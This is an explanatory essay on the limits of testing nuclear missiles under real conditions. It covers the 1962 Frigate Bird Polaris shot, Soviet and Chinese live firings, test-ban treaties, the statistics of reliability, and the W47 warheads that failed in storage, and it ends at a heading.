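# Weapons that cannot be tested under their real operating conditions

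## What a full test of a nuclear missile would require

A strategic missile is a rocket that carries one or more nuclear warheads to targets thousands of kilometres away. Those based on land are called intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and those fired from submarines are called submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). From the late 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed thousands of them and based much of their defence on the belief that the missiles would work, although nobody has ever fired a nuclear-armed one in war.

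The United States tested its nuclear warheads and missiles extensively, but almost always separately. By its own count it set off 1,054 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), and it flew missiles over the oceans throughout those decades. It has held only one end-to-end test, meaning a trial of the whole weapon from launch by its normal crew to the nuclear explosion at the target. On 6 May 1962 a submarine fired a Polaris missile towards an empty stretch of the Pacific, where its warhead exploded. GBH's *How North Korea's Nuclear Tests Could Get Even More Terrifying* (2017) describes the shot, code-named Frigate Bird, as the country's "first, and only" test of the kind. For the other missiles, designers had to rely on partial tests, inspection and calculation. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue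 that the first use of a superintelligent system will pose a similar difficulty, because nobody can rehearse it under real conditions and a failure might leave no second try.

### From the order to the explosion

In war, a launch begins with an order from a political leader, which must reach the launch crew in a form they can recognise as genuine. The crew then works through a countdown. Staff can practise both steps without firing a missile, and US crews run simulated countdowns that stop just short of launch.

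A missile's flight, from launch to detonation, takes about half an hour. *Chasing Gravity's Rainbow* (Wilkes, van Frank and Hayes, 1991), a study of US missile testing in the Pacific, describes it phase by phase. The missile leaves its silo, or a submarine ejects it from a tube and it breaks the surface of the sea. Rocket stages burn one after another for a few minutes and drop away. Meanwhile, gyroscopes measure the missile's turns and accelerometers its changes of speed, and the guidance system corrects any departure from the path calculated before launch. After the last stage separates, a small vehicle called the bus coasts through space with the payload, points itself in set directions and releases the re-entry vehicles at set times. Each re-entry vehicle is a heat-shielded body that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere. This descent takes less than a minute, during which the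 shield slowly vaporises and carries heat away. Finally, a fuze must detonate the warhead at the right moment.

Engineers can test much of this one part at a time. The US military fires rocket stages from ageing missiles on the ground and X-rays them for flaws, partly because ground tests yield more measurements than a flight and so reveal trends. Engineers can also check gyroscopes on a bench and launch a new re-entry vehicle on an old rocket. The one for the Navy's Trident missile flew on modified Minuteman boosters. Some fuze tests apparently require the re-entry vehicle to hit land. Wilkes and colleagues wrote that the Air Force was aiming unarmed re-entry vehicles at Illeginni, a Pacific island less than a kilometre long, several times a year, and fuze testing was the only explanation they could find. Engineers can explode the warhead by itself at the bottom of a shaft.

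Other links can be tested realistically only in combination. The bus cannot release anything realistically until a booster has carried it into space, and bench tests of a guidance system leave out the shaking from the motors beneath it. A flight test covers these, and the fuller versions include every link from the crew to the fuze. Wilkes and colleagues point out that the nuclear device is the one component that does not normally fly, and a dummy of similar size and weight takes its place. They call the flights dress rehearsals for nuclear war, but "not full dress rehearsals". North Korea had divided its testing in the same way when GBH reported on it in 2017, exploding warheads in deep chambers and flying missiles without them on steep, shortened paths.

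A device exploded underground has not first gone through rocket vibration, the cold of space and violent braking in the atmosphere. A test flight puts a re-entry vehicle through all of these, but the vehicle carries nothing that can produce a nuclear explosion. Laboratories can partly make up for this by shaking, chilling and heating a warhead beforehand. Only a test that combines flight and nuclear detonation can directly show whether a live warhead responds to its own fuze at the end of a real flight.

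Reliability is the probability that a weapon works when someone uses it. Suppose the chain has nine links (order, crew, launch, boost, guidance, separation, re-entry, fuzing, explosion) and each works 98 times in 100 when tested alone. Multiplying these probabilities gives a reliability of 0.98⁹, or about 0.83, for the whole weapon. This calculation is valid only if a failure in one link does not affect the others, and if each link behaves in the assembled weapon as it did alone. No number of separate tests can confirm either condition.

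### What stands in the way

Missiles sometimes fail in flight, which is reason enough to hesitate before putting a live warhead on one. The MX, a ten-warhead ICBM of the 1980s, did so well in its development flights that the Air Force shortened the series. Flight 18 then became its first operational test, in which a military crew flies a production missile under conditions as close to wartime as the range allows. The missile went out of control and was destroyed 160 km from its launch site at Vandenberg, California. Its warheads were dummies, but if they had been live, everyone downrange would have depended on the safety devices inside them.

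A full test would also drop spent rocket stages over North America, because US ICBMs stand in silos in the interior of the country and the early stages would fall along the wartime route. The Air Force therefore moves missiles to the Californian coast and fires them over the Pacific, but even there it has met objections. It planned to test the MX at extended range by firing two unarmed missiles more than 12,000 km into the sea off Tasmania. When the plan became public, Wilkes and colleagues recount, there was uproar in Australia. The prime minister, Bob Hawke, who had secretly agreed to the use of Australian facilities, had to withdraw permission, and the Air Force found no substitute site at full range. New Zealand's prime minister, David Lange, said in 1984 that his government would not have permitted a similar plan, which the Navy had already abandoned, to fire unarmed missiles into waters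 east of New Zealand.

Fallout makes a test with a live warhead far more dangerous than one without. An underground test can keep most of its radioactive debris in the rock, but a missile's warhead explodes in the air or at the surface, where nothing contains the debris. The 15-megaton US Castle Bravo test in 1954 contaminated the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. To rehearse an attack on a buried silo exactly, the warhead would have to explode at or near ground level, which throws up more radioactive dirt than a higher explosion.

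A realistic test could also start a nuclear war. If an adversary's radars and satellites detected a missile rising from an operational silo field towards its territory, the launch would look like the beginning of an attack, and its leaders would have half an hour or less to decide how to respond. Prior notice and a harmless direction reduce the danger, but they also remove the surprise and the wartime route, which a full test should include.

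Even a government that accepted all these risks could not recreate the war in which the missile would be used. Its real operating conditions include an enemy attack under way, with silos shaken by explosions, broken communications, crews who believe the order is real, and a large part of the force launching at once. The Navy's routine submarine tests come fairly close in some respects. A submarine chosen at random on patrol returns to port, exchanges the live re-entry vehicles on two to five missiles for instrumented ones, goes back to sea, and receives its firing order over its tactical communication links. But the crew knows from the trip to port what sort of order to expect. The procedure for ICBMs is slower, with four months between the selection of a missile and its firing from California.

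### Legal and political limits since 1958

Governments have also restricted testing. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of explosive tests, announced that it was suspending them. In August President Eisenhower proposed a one-year moratorium if the Soviets also refrained from testing. The pause, which interrupted work on the Polaris warhead, lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of the summer of 1961. The United States followed in September. The dates come from the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*.

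The Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force in October 1963, after a Senate debate in which the untested state of the missile force was an issue. It bans nuclear test explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The atmospheric ban is the one that matters for missiles, because their warheads explode in the air. Frigate Bird took place during the roughly two years between the moratorium and the treaty. In a 2004 article quoted by the Submarine Force Museum, Edward Whitman says the Navy never repeated the test because of the treaty.

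Explosive tests continued underground. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, although it did not formally enter into force until December 1990. The Polaris warhead of 1962 had a yield of roughly 600 kilotons, so under the cap designers could no longer test a warhead of that size at full yield, even underground.

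The United States halted all explosive nuclear tests in 1992. The law behind the halt forbids underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since, so the prohibition no longer applies. The United States still refrains from testing under a voluntary moratorium, which successive presidents have reaffirmed. The Congressional Research Service estimates that resuming tests would take 24 to 36 months.

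The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, would ban every nuclear explosion. It is not in force. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified by 24 September 2026, but the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying (the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999); India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023.

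The moratorium has come under strain. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and as of late September 2026 there had been none. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for warheads, announced that an underground experiment in Nevada on 30 September used chemical explosive (NNSA, 2026). The last nuclear explosion anywhere was North Korea's in September 2017. A return to underground testing would not bring back the end-to-end test, because delivering a live warhead to its target by missile would break the 1963 treaty, to which the United States is still a party.

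### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the obstacles fell away and a government could fire a few missiles from launch to explosion. How much would it learn? Let R be the true reliability. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. The confidence bound is the lowest reliability still consistent with the results at a chosen level of confidence C. With no failures it is the value of R at which so good a run would have had a probability of only 1 − C:

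R = (1 − C)^(1/n)

At 90% confidence, one successful test shows only that a missile's reliability is at least 10%. Ten straight successes raise that lower bound to 79%. Showing at least 90% reliability takes 22 straight successes, 95% takes 45, and 99% takes 230.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff required enough early operational tests to give 90% confidence that a missile's reliability was no more than ten percentage points below its success rate in those tests. Twenty-two flights without a failure would meet that standard. Real series include failures and so need more flights, generally 30 to 40 by the estimate of Wilkes and colleagues. Each flight uses up a missile, and they estimated that the Air Force would fire about 120 MX missiles over 15 years to maintain confidence in the 100 it then planned to deploy. Later in an ICBM's life, the rate falls to about six flights a year. Another 22 flights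 then take nearly four years, so the last missiles tested are older than the first.

The formula assumes that missiles are tested under the conditions in which they would be used, and for strategic missiles that assumption fails. More money can reduce a shortage of tests, but more tests of the same kind would not fix this problem. A thousand straight successes from California with dummy warheads would give a bound of 99.8%, but only on the reliability of missiles fired from California with dummy warheads. Something present only in war (the live warhead, the real route, the enemy's attack) could defeat a missile that would have passed its flight test. If the probability of this is d, wartime reliability is R × (1 − d), where R is the reliability measured by the flight tests. The tests give no information about d, because all thousand flights would have gone just as well if d were one half.

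Engineers must therefore estimate d by other means, and even a single shot with a live warhead can help them more than the 10% figure suggests. The formula assumes that missiles fail independently of one another, but a design error can disable every missile of a type. One success rules out any error that would have made all of them fail under the conditions of that shot, though not a fault that affects only one missile in three.

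## Missiles fired with live warheads, 1956 to 1966

The first Polaris submarine, USS George Washington, left on patrol on 15 November 1960 with sixteen armed missiles. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* attributes the date to a crash effort. The Navy had planned on 1963, but the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led the secretary of defense to ask for the warhead by October 1960. Because of the pause in explosive tests, nobody had yet exploded the warhead in the packaged form that the submarines carried. Nobody had done so by the end of 1961 either, when all five first-generation boats had completed at least one patrol.

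The Navy got its chance when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The Soviets set off 45 nuclear explosions in 65 days, fourteen of them larger than a megaton. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) describes how poorly prepared the United States was to respond, having dismantled most of its test organisation during the pause. William Ogle, a Los Alamos physicist, was scientific deputy to the commander of the task force that ran the American tests in the Pacific.

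By the start of November 1961 the Navy had picked a submarine, the new USS Ethan Allen, and set aside four missiles. At that stage it planned to hold the test in the Atlantic, about 350 miles south-west of Ascension Island. But on 2 November the National Security Council gave first priority to new warhead designs and the study of weapon effects, ahead of proof tests of complete weapons. The Polaris shot became part of Operation Dominic, the Pacific test series, only on 3 March 1962, the day after President Kennedy announced that the United States would resume testing in the atmosphere.

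*Operation Dominic I*, the Defense Nuclear Agency's official history of the series, gives the shot two objectives. The main one was to prove the system when a regular crew fired it under conditions like those of war, and the second was to prove the warhead in its packaged form. Engineers had tested all the parts of Polaris separately and in various combinations since 1957, but no earlier trial had run from launch to detonation.

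### The shot of 6 May 1962

Ethan Allen left Charleston, South Carolina, on 16 April, passed through the Panama Canal and reached the launch area on 2 May. The launch area was in open ocean about 2,790 km east-north-east of Christmas Island, the British possession that served as headquarters. An aircraft carrier, four destroyers and a range safety ship, USS Norton Sound, met the submarine there. Two more submarines, Carbonero and Medregal, waited at periscope depth about 25 miles from the aim point with instruments to measure the yield.

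Technicians had fitted all four missiles with tracking beacons, a system for destroying the missile in flight, and batteries to power both. They had also dismantled the fuze that would have set off the warhead at the surface if the airburst failed, because a surface burst could have produced heavy fallout. An officer on Norton Sound had authority to destroy the missile if radar did not pick it up as it left the water, if radar lost it later, or if its path would carry the warhead outside a danger area 222 km in radius. Planners had chosen a launch point from which even the longest possible flight would end short of inhabited land, but by only five nautical miles.

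Rehearsals on 3 and 4 May went well, except that the radio link to Christmas Island kept failing. The commander postponed the launch to a later hour the next day, and the rest of the Pacific Fleet stopped transmitting on certain frequencies. On 6 May the task force aimed for a detonation at 11:00. Rain threatened to wash radioactive debris onto fishermen near the danger area, and the countdown stopped for an hour, then twice more for half an hour each. Minor faults aboard the submarine, an aircraft out of position and cloud over the launch area caused further delays through the early afternoon.

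Ethan Allen fired at 14:17:49. The missile flew 1,020 nautical miles (1,890 km) and its warhead exploded 12 minutes and 27 seconds after launch, at about 11,000 feet (3,350 m). Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Dominic* gives a yield of 600 kilotons and a miss of roughly 2,200 yards, which agrees with the 1.25 miles the Submarine Force Museum reports. Aircraft began collecting samples of the cloud 70 minutes later. Only one of the 335 radiation badges worn on Norton Sound registered any radiation, and that reading was tiny.

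Accounts differ on which version of Polaris flew. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Federation of American Scientists' *SSBN-608 Ethan Allen-Class FBM Submarines* identify it as the A-1, the first generation. A photograph caption reproduced in WordDisk's *Operation Dominic Frigate Bird nuclear explosion* calls it an A-2. The laboratory is the better authority because it built the warhead. The caption's mistake is easy to explain, since Ethan Allen had made the first underwater launch of an A-2 in October 1961, according to a naval chronology on HistoryCentral. According to the same chronology, the A-2 became operational on 26 June 1962, seven weeks after Frigate Bird, when Ethan Allen left Charleston with sixteen of them.

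### What one success established

The shot justifiably excited Washington. Time's *The Atom Bingo Blast* presented it as proof that the United States had a warhead that could survive re-entry. One success ruled out any design fault that would have made every such warhead fail on a similar flight.

Edward Whitman later made much bigger claims for the test in the article quoted by the Submarine Force Museum. He wrote that it "certainly eliminated any remaining uncertainty" about the submarine force, and that it showed a front-line boat carrying out its mission on short notice. The timetable does not support the claim of short notice, because the order came nine weeks before the launch. The submarine had two full rehearsals and a cleared stretch of ocean, and the countdown was delayed for more than three hours to get better conditions. Rear Admiral Levering Smith, the technical head of the Polaris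 programme, was on board. An ordinary crew did fire the missile, but under conditions unlike those of an ordinary patrol.

A more serious dispute is whether the warhead represented the stockpile. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, found that critics doubted this because the warhead had been modified before the test. Livermore calls the missile a stockpile Polaris. Both descriptions could be true, since the Navy could have taken a missile from stock and then modified its warhead.

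How much this matters depends on what the engineers changed. A wartime missile would lack the beacons and the destruct system, but these had no role in making the warhead explode. Removing the surface fuze took away a backup, so in that respect the test was harder to pass than a wartime shot. If engineers changed the nuclear device or its firing circuits, however, a successful test would show only that the altered version worked. They would still have to argue from drawings or bench tests that the alteration made no difference, and the critics wanted a test that made such an argument unnecessary.

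Even if the missile had been perfectly typical, the test would have been a sample of one. By the confidence bound explained earlier, a single success shows with 90% confidence only that reliability is at least 10%. If the warhead differed from the stockpile in a way that mattered, there were no relevant trials and so there is no bound. One shot in 1962 also could not have shown how warheads would age, and a safety device in this type of warhead was later found to fail in storage.

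The miss distance needs similar care. FAS repeats the boast that the missile hit "right in the pickle barrel". Two kilometres would hardly have mattered to a 600-kiloton attack on a city or a naval base, though a missile silo might well have survived it. But one miss says little about the accuracy of a missile type. The usual measure is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads are expected to land. If misses scatter around the target in the standard bell-shaped pattern, equally in all directions, the chance of a miss no larger than r is

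P = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

Under this formula, a single miss of 2 km is compatible, at 90% confidence, with any CEP from about 1 km to more than 7 km. The formula also assumes that the pattern of shots is centred on the target, which cannot be checked from one shot.

It was also unclear how far the result applied to other missiles, especially the land-based ICBMs that made up most of the US missile force. A warhead that has flown 1,890 km re-enters at roughly 4 km per second. One that has flown 10,000 km re-enters at about 7 km per second, with about three times as much energy per kilogram, most of which has to go into the air and the heat shield. The shields also differed. The Polaris re-entry vehicle absorbed heat in a mass of beryllium, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, whereas later vehicles had shields that vaporised. ICBM designers could therefore learn little from Frigate Bird beyond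 the fact that the general idea worked.

### The Atlas test that did not happen

The Air Force also wanted to fire a missile with a live nuclear warhead, using the Atlas, the first American ICBM. The idea grew out of an earlier plan for a shot with a conventional warhead. Sugden (1959), in *Vandenberg*, reported that plan to the test office of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of warheads. Strategic Air Command would fire an Atlas from California at a tower on Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, where the conventional warhead would explode.

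Officials responsible for the atoll disliked this plan. A memorandum of January 1960, *SAC Plans to Use Eniwetok for Atlas Shots*, raised concerns about the safety of staff working there. It noted that range officers could destroy a missile that was plainly off course, but could not detect errors of less than 20 miles during flight. The Navy, which ran the Pacific range, promised not to approve shots into the lagoon.

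By the beginning of November 1961 the Air Force planned to use a nuclear warhead instead of a conventional one. It would launch an Atlas from Vandenberg and explode the warhead at 8,400 feet over open water, 262 miles from Taongi, the northernmost of the Marshall Islands. Planners discussed a date of 15 November, although they had not settled how to measure the result. Air Force headquarters approved the plan with changes. Strategic Air Command had to choose a target outside the Trust Territory, the islands, including Taongi, that the United States administered on behalf of the United Nations. Headquarters also asked for extra nuclear safety measures at Vandenberg. On 3 November Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the services to continue preparing tests of Atlas, Polaris and ASROC, a nuclear depth charge carried by a rocket.

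The Atlas test, known as Angel Fire and Dial Right, then stalled. When the order to begin testing reached the task force on 24 April 1962, the Polaris shot had a date and the ASROC crews were rehearsing, but according to Ogle the organisers "were still arguing about the Atlas systems test". The test never took place. The Defense Nuclear Agency's fact sheet *DOMINIC I* lists all 36 detonations of the series, and none came from an Atlas.

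A live test of an Atlas faced several obstacles. The missile had to be launched from the Californian coast, whereas a Polaris could be launched from an empty patch of sea and, if it failed early, would fall into waters that the Navy had cleared. A guidance error too small for the range officers to notice could put the nuclear explosion 20 miles off target. The government had also already ranked proof tests below the development of new weapons. The possible consequences of a failure became clear within weeks, when the task force began launching warheads on Thor rockets for its high-altitude tests. Four of those launches failed, and one rocket blew up on its pad and spread plutonium over the launch site.

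The Air Force plan named only Atlas. Titan and Minuteman were just entering service in 1962, and from October 1963 the Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited detonating their warheads in the atmosphere. Opponents of the treaty cited the lack of a live-warhead test of either missile. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told senators in 1963 that the way to prove a weapon was to take one at random from the stockpile and have its ordinary unit fire and detonate it. No American ICBM has ever been proven by that standard.

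Airdrops partly tested the warheads. Bombers dropped 29 devices over the Pacific during Dominic. According to Joint Task Force Eight's *1962 Pacific Nuclear Tests (Operation Dominic)* (1964), one purpose of the drops off Christmas Island was to proof-test designs that had never been exploded but were already in the stockpile or about to enter it. Technicians mounted each device in a bomb case with its own fuzing and firing parts, so the drop showed whether the nuclear device worked but did not test the missile's fuze or expose the device to the vibration of launch and the heat of re-entry.

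Even so, the drops exposed a shortfall in one of the two warheads competing for a place on Minuteman. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, it yielded 670 kilotons in a shot called Questa, in early May, when its designers expected a megaton. A later version reached a megaton in July, after production had begun in June. A live Minuteman flight in place of Questa would have revealed the same problem, but at far greater cost, and a failure in flight would have revealed nothing about the yield.

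The Navy tested ASROC five days after Frigate Bird. The destroyer Agerholm fired the rocket at a raft four kilometres away, and its warhead exploded under water about 40 seconds later. The official purpose was again to prove that a weapon worked in the hands of a regular crew. Although ASROC is not a strategic missile, the shot shows that the proof tests that went ahead in 1962 were ones a ship could carry out far from land.

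### Soviet and Chinese firings

The Soviet Union had fired several missiles to a nuclear explosion, one of them from a submarine, before the Frigate Bird test in May 1962, and China did so in 1966. The caption reproduced by WordDisk is therefore wrong to describe Frigate Bird as the only end-to-end test of a strategic nuclear missile "ever carried out by either side during the Cold War". The Soviet and Chinese details were published long afterwards, and the exact dates of the R-12 and R-14 shots are less certain than the other details.

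| Date | Missile | Route | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 1956 | R-5M (Soviet) | Kapustin Yar, near the Volga, to the desert by the Aral Sea; 1,200 km | 0.3 kilotons |
| 12 and 16 September 1961 | R-12 (Soviet), two shots | Arctic mainland to Novaya Zemlya | About 1 megaton each |
| 20 October 1961 | R-13 (Soviet) | Submarine at sea to Novaya Zemlya | 1.45 megatons |
| 6 May 1962 | Polaris A-1 (US) | Submarine at sea to open ocean; 1,890 km | 600 kilotons |
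| 8 September 1962 | R-14 (Soviet) | Eastern Siberia to Novaya Zemlya; about 3,500 km | Nearly 2 megatons |
| 27 October 1966 | DF-2A (Chinese) | Shuangchengzi, in north-west China, to Lop Nur; almost 900 km | 12 kilotons |

The caption would still be wrong if "strategic" covered only ICBMs and submarine missiles, which would exclude the medium- and intermediate-range R-5M, R-12 and R-14. The submarine K-102 fired an R-13, with a warhead more than twice as powerful as the Polaris warhead, six and a half months before Ethan Allen fired a Polaris. The R-13 had a shorter range than Polaris and the boat had to surface to launch it, but the trial included both a launch from a submarine at sea and a nuclear explosion on the test range.

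The Defense Nuclear Agency was more careful on this point, and called Frigate Bird the first operational test of a strategic nuclear missile by the United States or the "Free World". Elsewhere on the same list, it wrongly claimed the first detonation of any warhead after ballistic re-entry, which the R-5M had achieved in 1956. Frigate Bird was a response to the burst of Soviet testing that included the R-12 and R-13 shots, so the Soviet side had already done what the Navy set out to do.

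In 1956 the Soviet R-5M became the first missile to carry a live nuclear warhead to its target, and it entered service a few months later. Soviet designers used the shot to test whether a nuclear device would survive the flight and detonate at the end of it. But the yield was only 0.3 kilotons, while the service warhead was meant to produce tens of kilotons, so the shot did not test the full yield, which required other tests. Critics of Frigate Bird complained that its warhead was not the one in the stockpile, and that complaint applies more strongly to the R-5M.

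The firings of 1961 and 1962 came closer to the conditions of deployment. Missile troops launched the R-12s from a temporary field position, and the warheads exploded with roughly their full power. The R-14 carried a warhead of nearly two megatons about 3,500 km across Siberia, nearly twice as far as the Frigate Bird missile flew. No American government would have contemplated the equivalent, a live firing from Montana across the western states. The Soviet Union could do it because Siberia is thinly populated and Soviet leaders did not have to face a legislature, a free press or the prime minister of a neighbouring democracy.

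China took a large risk when it tested a live nuclear warhead on a DF-2A missile. The flight path crossed Chinese towns and a main railway line, and the missile's predecessor, the DF-2, had crashed shortly after launch on its first flight in 1962. China had exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, and it wanted to answer foreign commentators who said it had a bomb but no means of delivering it. The authorities first flew missiles without a nuclear charge along the route, fitted a self-destruct system, and moved people out from under part of the path. Seven men stayed in a bunker near the pad to launch the missile. On 27 October 1966 it flew to the Lop Nur test site in about nine minutes, and its warhead exploded above the target. China had not signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, so the treaty did not prohibit the test.

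Despite the risk, the shots provided very little statistical evidence about each type of missile. Two successes with the R-12 give a lower bound of 32% on its success rate at 90% confidence, compared with 10% for each of the others. The shots involved six different missiles with different warheads, and a success with one does not count as a success for another, so pooling all seven to get a bound of 72% would not be valid. The list may also make the Soviet record look better than it was, since a government that kept its successful shots secret for decades had even more reason to hide a failure.

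The live shots showed each state that its own designers could make a warhead, a fuze and a re-entry vehicle that worked together at the end of a flight. China learned a great deal from its 1966 shot, because it had exploded its first nuclear device only two years earlier. By 1962 the United States had done far more flight tests and explosive tests, so its engineers learned less from a live shot. It was more useful for persuading others, at home and in Moscow, that American missiles worked.

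None of the seven missiles in the table was an ICBM. ICBMs have been central to the nuclear forces of both superpowers for more than sixty years, but no country is known to have fired one with a live nuclear warhead that detonated at its target.

### A threat in 2017

The idea came up again in September 2017. After President Trump told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy" North Korea, Kim Jong Un promised a response at the highest level. When reporters in New York asked what that could mean, his foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said it might be a hydrogen bomb test of unprecedented scale in the Pacific. He added that the decision was Kim's and that he did not know what Kim would choose.

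The obvious reading of Ri's statement was that a missile would carry the bomb, though he did not say so, and a ship or an aircraft could have carried it. North Korea had tested what it called a hydrogen bomb underground on 3 September, and had twice fired a missile over Japan into the Pacific in the weeks before he spoke. Foreign experts still questioned whether its warheads could survive re-entry. Firing a missile with a live warhead would have settled that question, much as the DF-2A launch in 1966 settled doubts about China's capability.

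A North Korean test would have been much more dangerous. China fired over its own people, while a North Korean missile on the route of those earlier flights would have carried a live warhead over Japan. North Korea could hardly have cleared the sea and air around the target, as the US Navy did with a carrier group and patrol aircraft. No one watching on radar could have told the test from an attack. If North Korea had announced the test beforehand, the United States and Japan would have had to decide whether to try to shoot the missile down. Without warning, they would have had minutes to work out what was coming.

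North Korea did not carry out the threat. No state is known to have launched a missile and detonated its nuclear warhead since China did so in October 1966. China also carried out the last atmospheric nuclear test, on 16 October 1980, and every known nuclear explosion since then has been underground.

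## The Polaris warhead and a safety device that failed in storage

In the Frigate Bird test, USS Ethan Allen fired a W47 warhead, the type that armed the first two generations of Polaris missile. About a year later, engineers found that a safety device in other W47s was sticking. By August 1965 they judged that roughly three-quarters of the newer, higher-yield W47s would not explode at all.

Livermore had taken on the W47 before it knew how to build one. In July 1956, at a Navy-sponsored study of anti-submarine warfare, the physicist Edward Teller argued that a much lighter one-megaton warhead was feasible within five years. When asked whether the idea could apply to the Navy's ballistic missile, he replied, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Teller's remarks committed it to a warhead well beyond its proven capability. The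 deadline set after Sputnik left the laboratory about three years, and the moratorium on explosive tests covered most of the last two.

### One-point safety

A nuclear warhead contains conventional explosive, which must detonate in a precisely coordinated way to start the nuclear reaction. A fire or a fall could instead set the explosive off at one point. A warhead is one-point safe if such an accident causes no significant nuclear explosion, although the conventional explosive may still scatter plutonium. By the 1980s, the American rule was that a detonation beginning at the most sensitive point could have no more than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT.

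No series of tests could show that directly, because reaching 90% confidence would require about 2.3 million trials without a failure. Designers instead try to identify the worst point, set off the explosive there, and calculate the rest.

In 1958, shortly before the moratorium, Livermore tried this with the W47 and got a nuclear yield of about 100 tons, roughly 50,000 times the later limit. Livermore would normally have redesigned the primary, the fission stage that triggers the rest of the warhead, and tested it again, but the moratorium ruled out another test.

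The B28 bomb had a similar problem that was easier to fix. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) describes how scientists realised that their safety tests of the bomb had not covered the worst case. Strategic Air Command put missions in Europe on hold. An earlier explosive test had already supplied data on a safer design, so the scientists could switch production to it. Livermore had no tested alternative for the W47.

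It therefore added a mechanical safing device, an obstruction that prevented a nuclear explosion until a small motor moved it out of the way during arming. Other warheads already used such devices successfully, and according to Miller and two colleagues, all Livermore managers, the designers had every confidence in this one. But the device had to stay in place through years of handling and then move completely out of the way, once, on command. If it jammed, the warhead remained safe and looked normal from outside, but it was a dud.

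### How engineers found the fault

In December 1961, five months before Frigate Bird, a scheduled inspection revealed corrosion in the fissile material of some W47 warheads. Engineers feared that the corroded warheads would produce a much lower yield or none. They exploded one, and the yield was low but acceptable. They used the result to determine how much corrosion they could tolerate, and replaced about a fifth of the stock.

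In 1963 engineers discovered that the safing device would start moving but not finish. The motor seemed too weak to overcome friction, so they fitted a stronger one and used the new design in the higher-yield W47 that entered service that year. But in August 1965, in a test without a nuclear explosion, the device in one of the newer warheads moved only halfway.

Miller and colleagues blame chemical corrosion, which they say "did not lend itself to a viable engineering solution". Livermore gave up on the device and replaced the primary with one already known to be one-point safe without an obstruction. An explosive test certified the new combination. By late 1967, seven years after the first Polaris patrol, the Atomic Energy Commission was going ahead with rebuilding the entire W47 stock.

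### Half or three-quarters

Published estimates of the share of W47 warheads that were duds range from half to three-quarters. Miller and colleagues, who had the best access to the records, gave no percentage. They wrote that the device failed in many of the warheads sampled, from which they inferred that "a large fraction" of all W47s were duds, and that the problem was growing with age. The laboratory's short history of Polaris ends with the success of Frigate Bird and does not mention the duds.

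The percentages come from unclassified accounts from the 1980s, which relied mainly on a 1983 study by Jack Rosengren. According to these accounts, about three in four warheads of the higher-yield version were duds (108 of the 144 then deployed), as were about half of all W47s. The familiar range of "50 to 75%" probably merges these two figures, which describe different groups of warheads. Later writers cite that range to Harvey and Michalowski (1994), *Nuclear weapons safety*, a study of accident risks in the Trident missile that appeared almost thirty years after the failures and is at best a secondary source for the W47.

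Even the figure of 108 looks more like a calculation than a count, because it is exactly three-quarters of 144. Engineers probably tested a sample, and someone scaled the result up to 144. If they tested only four warheads and three jammed, the true proportion could have been between 25% and 99%, with 90% confidence. A larger sample would narrow that range, but the accounts do not give the sample size.

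Popular accounts, without citing sources, date the three-quarters figure to 1966 and add that faults limited the number of W47s in service to 300, out of more than a thousand built.

If the three-quarters failure estimate is right, an average of four warheads would have exploded from a submarine carrying sixteen of the higher-yield type, before allowing for any missile failures. American planners had assigned targets to all sixteen, although the Soviet Union would still have had reason to fear four.

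### Why the live shot missed it

Production W47s first became available in April 1960, so the one that flew in May 1962 was about two years old at most. The stock that alarmed engineers in 1965 was not much older, since the higher-yield version had entered service only in February 1963. The Frigate Bird warhead may have been too new to have developed the fault, or the fault may already have been common and this warhead escaped it. Even if half the stock had been defective, the test would have had an even chance of success.

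More shots would have reduced the role of luck. Forty successes out of forty in the spring of 1962 would have raised the lower bound on reliability from 10% to 94%, at 90% confidence. But that bound would have applied only to warheads of the same age and condition as those fired. Because corrosion was continually changing the stock, the Navy would still have known nothing about how the same warheads would behave in 1965.

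Finding the jammed devices required no nuclear explosion. If three-quarters were defective, bench tests of four randomly chosen warheads would have found at least one failure 99.6% of the time. A single live shot tested every step in the sequence, but only once and on a young warhead, while bench tests checked just the safety device, in the older warheads where the fault had developed.

The Navy's other proof test of 1962 was of the ASROC depth charge, which carried the W44 warhead. Miller and colleagues list the W44 among seven designs that later proved unexpectedly sensitive to radioactive decay inside the warhead. The list also includes the W49, which armed an early version of the Atlas. Even if the Air Force had been allowed to fire a live Atlas with a new warhead, the result could not have shown how an old one would perform.

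### The dispute between Rosengren, Livermore and Kidder

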